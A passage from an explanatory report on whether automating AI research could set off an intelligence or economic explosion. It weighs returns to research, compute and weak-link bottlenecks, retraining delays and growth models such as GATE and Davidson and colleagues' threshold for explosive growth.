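| Same r, Davidson and Houlden's λ | 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| *GATE*'s defaults | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 0.95 | 6 years |

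Progress accelerates in all four rows, but the last takes more than four times as long as the first. "Tenfold within a year and a half" is therefore closer to the fast end of what the evidence on r supports, even before allowing for obstacles outside the model. An immediate speed-up would shorten all four durations by the same proportion.

### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The history of research provides plenty of evidence that they do. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all required much more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

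Jones's equation already includes this effect, since β is positive. The objection succeeds only if β is larger than λ, and a rising need for researchers does not show that it is. If a field needs 16 times as many researchers as it once did to keep improving at the same rate, its research effort has doubled four times. If efficiency doubled eight times over the same period, r is 2. If the technology could have done its own research, those eight doublings would have supplied 256 times as many researchers, more than the 16 times that the field needed.

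Thorstad's argument is stronger against the assumption that r stays above 1 for long. Davidson and Houlden themselves note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, and that software may become more like those fields. If r starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each time software efficiency doubles, it reaches 1 after five doublings, when software is 32 times as efficient as at the start. Progress slows after that.

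Researchers who accept the loop disagree about how long a software explosion would last. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and another sceptic, Barnett, doubt it would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while they expect it to last for at least several factors of ten. Past values of r do not show who is right, because they come from the early part of the curve. Diminishing returns are therefore a better argument against a long explosion than against a short one.

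### More workers or better ones

In the derivation above, A measures efficiency, so a rise in A means more digital researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence this way. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more effective.

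More copies of an AI system are not always a substitute for a better system. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, improvements in ability would enlarge the effective workforce by more than the model allows, and r would be higher. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency. If researchers measured progress by intelligence instead, they would find less output for the same effort, and r would be lower.

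The available estimates also measure a different efficiency from the one in the derivation. The number of digital researchers depends on how much compute it takes to run an AI system, but the estimates of r for AI use the compute needed to train one. When training takes less compute, a company can build a more capable system with the same chips, but converting that extra capability into a number of ordinary researchers requires a judgment.

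Davidson and Houlden decided that each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of the workforce. They based this on small machine-learning experiments that suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. If each doubling were equivalent to only one, their other adjustments would bring r to about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

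## What could slow the loop: compute, hard tasks and time

When the returns to research exceed 1, progress accelerates only if a larger digital workforce can get more research done. These AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not increase the number of chips. Some of the work may be too hard for them. Training a new model also takes months, no matter how many researchers there are.

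### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research needs compute both to run digital researchers and to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu ask what happens if the number of researchers grows while the compute for tests stays fixed. The extra researchers could make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully and dropping weak ideas early. But an idea meant for large models may eventually need a test on a large model, which more thinking cannot replace.

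Whitfill and Wu add this problem to Jones's equation by replacing L with a combination of cognitive labour and research compute. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between the two and γ the weight of compute in the combination. If AI can do all the cognitive labour, the condition for an explosion depends on σ.

| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | Returns to research exceed 1 |
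| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | They still exceed 1 when only labour's share counts |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas get easier to find |

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.6, so r is 1.67. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates. If σ is exactly 1 and labour and compute have equal weight, the left-hand side drops to 0.5 and progress slows. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

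These conditions concern the very long run, and research effort can grow a lot before it reaches a ceiling. With equal weights, unlimited labour can at most double research effort if σ is 0.5, but it can raise effort 16-fold if σ is 0.8 and 512-fold if σ is 0.9. An elasticity just below 1 could therefore still allow a large explosion, though not an endless one.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They give an elasticity of 2.58, which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises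 sixfold. On this estimate, lack of compute would not stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute differently, by how many training runs the size of its largest models a company could pay for. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the result is indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would not speed up research, and neither would running more experiments without adding researchers.

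An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth, researchers' pay stays the same, the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger, and the company buys a hundred times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity measured in raw compute is 2, because a tenfold price cut led to a hundredfold increase. But if we count large experiments instead, the elasticity is zero, because the company still runs the same number per researcher, even though each one costs ten times as much as before.

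Which of the two measures to use depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, more efficient algorithms do not relieve the shortage, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for the largest run by the same factor.

The data cannot settle this, mainly because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company spent on research. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This meant assuming that the number of large experiments a company could afford never changed. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the research compute being explained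 was calculated as a third of the training compute used to explain it.

The first estimate has problems too, as their checks show.

| Data | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

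Pricing chips differently moved the estimate from above 1 to 0.89. Below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find, yet they describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout.

AI systems might also get around the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. A fixed gain of this kind would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but AI systems that kept getting better at learning from small runs would keep adding useful experiments without adding chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, although they may learn little from such runs about what works at ever larger scales.

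Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI research can cope better than most fields because an AI system can quickly try a change, measure the result and learn from it. In biology, this feedback often requires slow and costly laboratory work.

### The weakest link in a research project

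Compute does not help with a task that AI cannot do at all. If a research project has ten steps of one day each and AI completes nine of them instantly, the project still takes a day. That is a tenfold speedup, but further improvement on the nine steps cannot make the project any faster. Economists call the remaining step a weak link.

The argument comes from models of the whole economy. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) explains that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth because essential tasks that lag behind eventually determine the pace of everything else. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a similar model in a 2026 working paper subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. The underlying pattern is the Baumol effect, in which tasks that do not improve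 make up a growing share of the total cost as other tasks become cheap.

How tight the limit is depends on how well progress on one task can compensate for a lack of progress on another. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI did all the other tasks at no cost, research output would be

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the same people could produce alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between labour and experiments as in Whitfill and Wu's model.

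| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

Weak links are therefore a strong objection to an explosion when AI can do half the tasks and a weaker one when it can do 99%. Tadepalli shows that progress can keep accelerating even if AI never takes over the last task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

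### Why both range and efficiency matter

Tadepalli separates AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. An AI that writes better code for the same cost counts as more efficient, because it could already write code. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies much the same determinants for research in any field: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

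Let a 1% rise in the level of technology raise efficiency by η% and shrink the share of tasks only people can do by μ%. With the number of chips and human researchers fixed, an explosion requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The left-hand expression is the efficiency returns, r applied to the compute needed to run AI systems. The right-hand expression is the capability returns, the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The smaller of the two determines the long-run pace.

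Rapid progress in efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, or the reverse. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the company has plenty of digital researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do almost any of the work, but the company has too few digital researchers because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

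Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold a year). For the capability returns, he uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Using the time that people need for METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His resulting estimate of the capability returns is 3.45.

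He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

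Whether the efficiency figure implies an explosion depends on how its measurements are weighted. It combines four measurements of annual growth, 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, with half the weight on the highest. The highest has the best case for extra weight because it is the only one that concerns the compute needed to run AI systems, but it comes from a small set of publicly available models over a short period. If all four counted equally, the efficiency returns would be 0.92 and there would be no explosion. If the lowest were left out, they would be about 1.26. The lowest measurement covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, and it is unclear how many of the other gains would continue if companies stopped adding chips.

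The capability figure has more room for error, but it rests on limited data: only 15 of the 96 tasks behind it take people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. The returns would fall by a similar amount if research tasks could not substitute for one another at all. Nobody has measured how far they can. Both changes together would lower the returns to about 0.5.

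Even when both conditions hold, the result may not look much like an explosion. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%, so it would take more than 40 doublings for progress to become ten times as fast. Tadepalli counts any sustained acceleration as an explosion, while Chan and colleagues reserve the term for years of progress compressed into months. Tadepalli's 49% therefore applies to a much weaker definition than theirs.

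The model leaves out compute for experiments, so its simulations assume that Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck does not limit progress. This makes an explosion look more likely than it should. The model also excludes full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. If AI became better than the best people at choosing what to research, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on one task, although other forecasts treat such superhuman judgement as a main cause of an explosion. Leaving out this judgement probably makes an explosion look less likely than it should.

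### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In Tadepalli's model, as in the equation economists usually choose, progress that keeps accelerating also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's simplest example of an equation that avoids this is

Ȧ = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one year, 170 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four, but it remains finite at every date. Under the rule Ȧ = A², with the same starting point, A becomes infinite after six months.

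The two differ in how quickly the doublings shorten. Under A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Under A log A, the tenth doubling takes about half as long as the fifth, and the hundredth about half as long as the fiftieth, so the doublings shorten too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

Ord suggests that such a rule could arise if AI researchers learn from one another. Each would then become slightly more productive as their number, A, grows, and their combined output could follow A log A. He concedes that few equations produce growth between exponential and singular, and that a small amount of duplicated effort or growing difficulty could push progress out of this range.

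The gap becomes much wider once the model includes generation time, the length of each trip round the loop. Each trip adds a finite amount to ability, so ability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many trips fit in before then. That is impossible if every trip takes at least an hour, however large the improvements become.

Singular growth requires the trips around the loop to get shorter, but that isn't always enough. If they take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, 100 trips take 5.2 years and 1,000 take 7.5, and the total grows without limit. If each trip takes half as long as the last, like the doublings in Solomonoff's toy model, even an improvement of one unit per trip adds up to infinity in a finite time. Ord concludes that singular growth depends almost entirely on how long each trip takes, and hardly at all on how much it achieves.

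Researchers who track doubling times could easily mistake accelerating growth for the approach to a singularity. If a new model comes out every year and each improves on the last by a larger factor than before, the average doubling time shrinks towards zero, even though each generation still takes a year. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite at every date.

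If each trip around the loop improved AI by the same proportion, a minimum generation time would also eventually stop growth from accelerating. Suppose every trip makes AI 50% better. At two trips a year, ability grows 2.25-fold a year. If automation cuts the trip to a minimum of one month, growth rises to about 130-fold a year and stays there. Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up while machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off as AI nears some limit on ability.

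This objection is weaker against a dangerous takeoff than against a singularity. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

### Training runs and the wait for the next model

AI companies can shorten some of their loops much more than others. In Ord's examples, revising the software around a model takes seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts advance too.

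For software, the main delay is the large training run that produces a new model, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month run, a company could complete at most four generations a year, however many digital researchers it had.

Companies could use better algorithms to shorten training runs. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time, a better model in the same time, or something in between. Ten runs of 100 days each take 1,000 days. If the first run takes 100 days and each later run takes half as long as the one before, all ten take about 200 days, but part of each efficiency gain goes to saving time instead of improving the model.

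Davidson examined this trade-off in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note. His theoretical analysis suggests that if software progress would accelerate without retraining, it would still accelerate with it, but more gradually. He also estimated the delay with a spreadsheet model.

| Length of the first training run | Effect of retraining on the explosion's length | Length of the explosion, except under very extreme assumptions |
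|---|---|---|
| 100 days | About 3 times longer | More than 10 months |
| 30 days | About 2 times longer | More than 7 months |

The delays are longer than his theoretical analysis predicts because that analysis assumes companies shorten their training runs as the explosion approaches. Retraining would therefore delay a company more if it were still using 100-day runs when AI took over its research.

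Ord accepts that shorter runs could speed up the loop for a while, but he expects training time to reach a minimum. That would rule out singular growth but still allow an explosion lasting ten months, since a great deal could happen before the minimum became the main constraint.

Companies can also add skills to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. They can do this through repeated post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Chan and colleagues list this as one possible way around long training runs but say it is unclear how far it can go. They know of no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes of any kind would slow AI research.

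Research may also contain steps that have to happen in order. Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort, but it assumes that extra researchers always speed up progress. With λ at 0.4, a million times as many researchers make progress about 250 times as fast, and adding more speeds it up further. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, progress has a maximum speed that adding researchers cannot raise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, argues that models of the feedback loop need another parameter for this limit. Digital researchers who think 30 times as fast as people, as Davidson and Houlden assume, would spend less time thinking between experiments, but they would still have to wait for each experiment to finish.

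## Feedback through computer chips and the wider economy

The software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips. AI could also increase the supply of compute, either by helping engineers design better chips or by raising economic output, which would pay for more chips. Both routes are slower than rewriting software because they involve factories and machinery, but they would ease the compute shortage that may hold back software research.

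Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to accelerate also have the longest delays.

### Workers that output can buy

In an ordinary economy, people can invest output in more machines, but they can't use it to produce more workers. Suppose output is K^0.3·L^0.7, where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by 23%. After a second doubling, there are four times as many machines but only 1.5 times as much output, so saving a constant share of output expands the stock of machines by a smaller and smaller percentage. Growth fades unless technology keeps improving or the population keeps growing.

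If AI can do the work of people, investment can add labour as well as capital. Output then grows at a steady percentage rate even without new ideas, as in Roodman's example with technology held fixed. The rate depends mainly on how much an AI worker costs.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that cost at $15,000. They combine a guess at the computing power of the human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, with the price of AI hardware in 2023. For a model based on the US economy, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

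cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At $15,000 the condition holds if s is at least 20%, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. If an AI worker cost $150,000 instead, the same saving rate would give growth of about 6%.

The estimate assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain and that machines wear out at far less than 30% a year. A chip that lasts five years loses about 20% of its value a year, and replacing such chips would offset much of the growth. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology and hardware prices constant, and both would probably improve.

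Once research also responds to higher output, growth can accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A·K^b, where K now includes AI workers and b would be 1 if doubling all of these inputs doubled output. Growth accelerates if

r + b > 1

The cited estimate of r for technology across the US economy is 0.32. That is far too low for research to sustain an explosion by itself, but here r only has to make up any gap between b and 1. Growth would accelerate even if scarce land, for example, reduced b to 0.7.

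### The condition for an explosion

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put all the loops into one model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more computing power. They use "explosive" to mean super-exponential, which is a different test from growth of 30% a year.

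Tracing a 1% increase in the AI workforce through the feedback loops shows where the threshold comes from. Let s, h and g be the shares of tasks that AI performs in software, hardware and general research, and let p be its share of tasks in producing goods and services. Each kind of research has its own β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Let ℓ be labour's share of national income.

- In software research, effort rises by s% and software eventually improves by s/βₛ%. The same chips can then run that many more AI workers.
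- In hardware research, chips improve by h/βₕ%, with the same effect.
- In production, output rises by ℓp% at first. Some of it pays for more buildings and ordinary machines, which brings the total to p%. If investment keeps its share of output, spending on chips also rises by p%.
- In general research, technology improves by g/β_g%. More buildings and machines again amplify the effect, so output and spending on chips rise by g/(ℓβ_g)%.

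If these responses add up to more than the original 1%, the AI workforce more than reproduces its own growth, and growth accelerates. The condition is

s/βₛ + h/βₕ + p + g/(ℓβ_g) > 1

The working paper's values for β are 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. Taking ℓ as 0.6, a typical figure for the United States, gives

s + 5h + p + 0.54g > 1

| Where AI performs the same share of tasks, f | Left-hand side | Share needed |
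|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 5f | 20% |
| Software research alone | f | 100% |
| Production alone | f | 100% |

The last two rows fall exactly on the threshold. With fully automated production, growth could be very fast but stays at a constant rate, as in the economy that buys its own workers. Fully automated software research is on the threshold because a β of 1 implies returns to research of 1. The evidence on software is consistent with values above or below 1.

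Hardware research accounts for five of the 7.5 units in the first row. Its β of 0.2 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort has been followed by about five doublings in chip performance. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a β of 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%. The low threshold therefore depends heavily on chips continuing the unusually rapid progress of past decades.

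In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a hardware research task does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a task in producing final goods. The condition above gives a ratio of five for production and nine for general research, so the tenfold figure fits general research better.

Automation can have large effects before it reaches the threshold, because each round of feedback leads to another. If each round produces half the gain of the one before, an initial gain of 1 grows to a total of 2 (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...). If each round produces nine-tenths, the total is 10. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks throughout the economy would double the long-run growth rate, and that an explosion would require automating 13%.

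### Six years to a singularity, and what could prevent it

Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. The left-hand side of the condition is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.03, or 1.33, well above the threshold. In the simulation, which they set to match recent trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years. An economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output.

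The six-year figure comes from equations that leave out bottlenecks. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between AI tasks and human tasks at 1, so AI's influence on output stays the same however many AI workers there are. With an elasticity below 1, that influence shrinks as the AI workforce grows, an effect Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening".

Suppose AI does 5% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and a 1% increase in AI labour initially raises output by 0.05%. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% increase raises output by only about 0.005%. AI would then have to do about 34% of tasks to restore the original effect, and a still larger share if AI labour kept growing.

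Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but find that an explosion can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This makes the 13% figure much less informative, because with bottlenecks, automating a fixed share of tasks is not enough, and the outcome depends on how quickly that share rises.

### Models that follow the whole chain

In 2023, Davidson modelled the spread of automation using what he called a compute-centric framework. In this model, more investment buys more compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting output and research enable further progress. He measured takeoff by the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years.

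*GATE* models a similar chain in more economic detail. One part turns investment into effective compute, which combines the number and quality of chips with software efficiency. A second part turns compute into the share of tasks AI can do, and a third turns automation into output and new investment. The model makes rapid expansion of factories and data centres costly, and it includes limits on energy and on the heat computing can release into the environment. An imaginary planner chooses the investment that is best for consumers over the long run.

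*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes results under two sets of assumptions. In the more cautious set, AI developers get less reward for discoveries that benefit others, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks.

| Version of *GATE* | Annual growth of world output |
|---|---|
| Default, 30% of tasks automated | Can exceed 20% |
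| Default, 50–70% of tasks automated | About 30% |
| Cautious, 40% of tasks automated | 12% |
| Cautious, near full automation | Above 30% |

*GATE* already includes bottlenecks, with an elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks, so it does not rely on the convenient assumption behind the 13% threshold. However, its results depend on very high spending. The planner's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The cautious assumptions about rewards and uncertainty lower the share only to about 15%.

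Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see obstacles the model omits. In the default version, the planner also knows how automation will unfold, which no real investor does. If actual investment stays far below the planner's choice, *GATE*'s growth rates should not be expected either. Potlogea and Ho consider its default figure of 23% growth for 2027 extremely unlikely.

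In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu draw on simpler models and reach a more cautious conclusion. Besides cheap AI workers and accelerating research, they consider a one-off surge in growth from rapid automation. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33% a year and could then fall back. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce inputs, alignment failures and a preference for human-made goods. They find none decisive, partly because critics often don't calculate how much growth their obstacle would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

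These models share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be. They all predict fast growth mainly because they assume output can buy substitutes for human workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called Davidson's earlier work and Erdil and Besiroglu's review useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

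### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. If machines were on course to replace labour and drive explosive growth, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) reports that Nordhaus still thought transformative AI might be more than 100 years away.

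His tests would work best if automation spread gradually. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double growth, and the change would show up in national statistics well before the explosion. But AI could also take over software research while doing almost nothing else. The economy would then be close to the threshold with little change in productivity or in capital's share of income. Poor productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but weaker evidence about how close AI research is to accelerating.

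### Broad automation or research first

Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that people overrate research as a source of growth. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to public and private research. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so replacing workers across the economy offers a much larger gain.

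In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one author clarifies that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour everywhere else. He accepts that technological progress is valuable, but thinks it also needs infrastructure, equipment and other workers, which broad automation would supply.

The historical figures are a poor guide to what would happen if research labour suddenly became abundant, because they measure how much research contributed while the number of researchers grew slowly. They also average over fields with very different returns. Davidson and colleagues' values for β imply that a given increase in research effort improves chips about 15 times as much as it improves technology in general.

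Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would go beyond a tenfold gain, because AI research needs experiments. They point out that compute for AI experiments and software efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. To gauge how well thought can replace experiments, they use an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, one estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. An elasticity that low would stop the explosion by the time it reached a tenfold gain. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

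They also doubt that AI will automate research before most other work. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or using microscopes. They argue that by the time AI could do all of that, it could do most ordinary jobs too.

This is persuasive for medicine but less so for AI research, most of which happens on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. Human AI researchers are expensive to employ, so it could be worth replacing them even with AI that is expensive to run. Companies know the work well and have records of it to train on. Few regulations require a human to do the research, and it can tolerate many failed ideas if a few are excellent,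 unlike surgery, where many mistakes would be unacceptable.

The reply also points out that Erdil and Barnett's case against the software loop ignores chip technology. Better chip designs would ease the compute shortage that they expect to stop the loop, but only after factories had produced the new chips. In the model above, hardware research has the strongest effect.

Both sides could be partly right, because broad automation could produce most of the eventual rise in output even if the automation of AI research came first and made it possible. The order affects how much warning people get. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion well before technology takes off. If AI companies automate their own research first, AI capabilities could advance a long way while most workplaces change little.

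### Energy, regulation and slow adoption

Energy would constrain an economic explosion more than a software one. If energy use grew as fast as output, growth of 30% a year would multiply energy use 14-fold in a decade. Greater efficiency could reduce that increase, but power stations and grids would still have to expand faster than they ever have in rich countries. This may limit how long explosive growth lasts more than whether it starts, since even a tripling of output over four years would count as explosive.

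Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only if governments around the world coordinated and kept the rules in place. Countries would have strong incentives to defect, and the falling cost of training AI would make the rules harder to enforce. Slowing growth in one country is much easier, because a government can require human doctors, drivers or lawyers. Such rules would weaken the economic loop but leave AI research largely untouched.

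Slow adoption may be the most immediate limit. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that *GATE* does not model the time businesses need to adopt new technology, or the robots needed for manual work. Its automation figures describe what AI can do, not what businesses use it for. The difference could decide whether growth accelerates. If AI could do half of all tasks but businesses used it for only a fifth of those, it would be doing 10% of all tasks, below even the 13% threshold.

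*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) compares forecasts that differ partly for this reason. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. The investment manager ARK Invest considers total growth of 7% plausible, and Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% once certain preconditions are met. Acemoglu's forecast covers the near future and Epoch AI's applies only after AI has passed demanding milestones, so a few years of weak growth would support his figure without refuting theirs.

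## What measurements of AI research show so far

A feedback loop in AI research could run for some time before it showed up in national statistics, so economists have begun to look for it inside AI companies. To tell whether the loop sustains itself, they need to measure how much an improvement in one generation of AI adds to the improvement in the next while chips, staff and money stay the same. Fast progress alone does not prove that it does, because the companies add more of these inputs every year, which would speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing.

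*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like that of an infectious disease. If the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. A disease with a reproduction number of 1.1 spreads slowly at first, while one at 0.9 can still cause many cases if travellers keep bringing it in. Similarly, AI progress could become self-amplifying before anyone noticed an acceleration, or new chips could make it very fast without making it self-amplifying.

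### How strong the loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the self-improvement loop into three effects. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. It expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiplies the three. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress accelerates even when chips and human staff stay fixed.

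Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. Data on past models suggest that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, if better algorithms help as much as extra training compute does. Nobody has measured how much a more capable model adds to research effort, but Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each ECI point would have to add about 15% for a takeoff to occur.

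At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort. The extra effort in time doubles efficiency again. At 9% a point, the same 4.5 points raise research effort by only about 47%, and each cycle adds less than the last.

The 9% is their rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about what a 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

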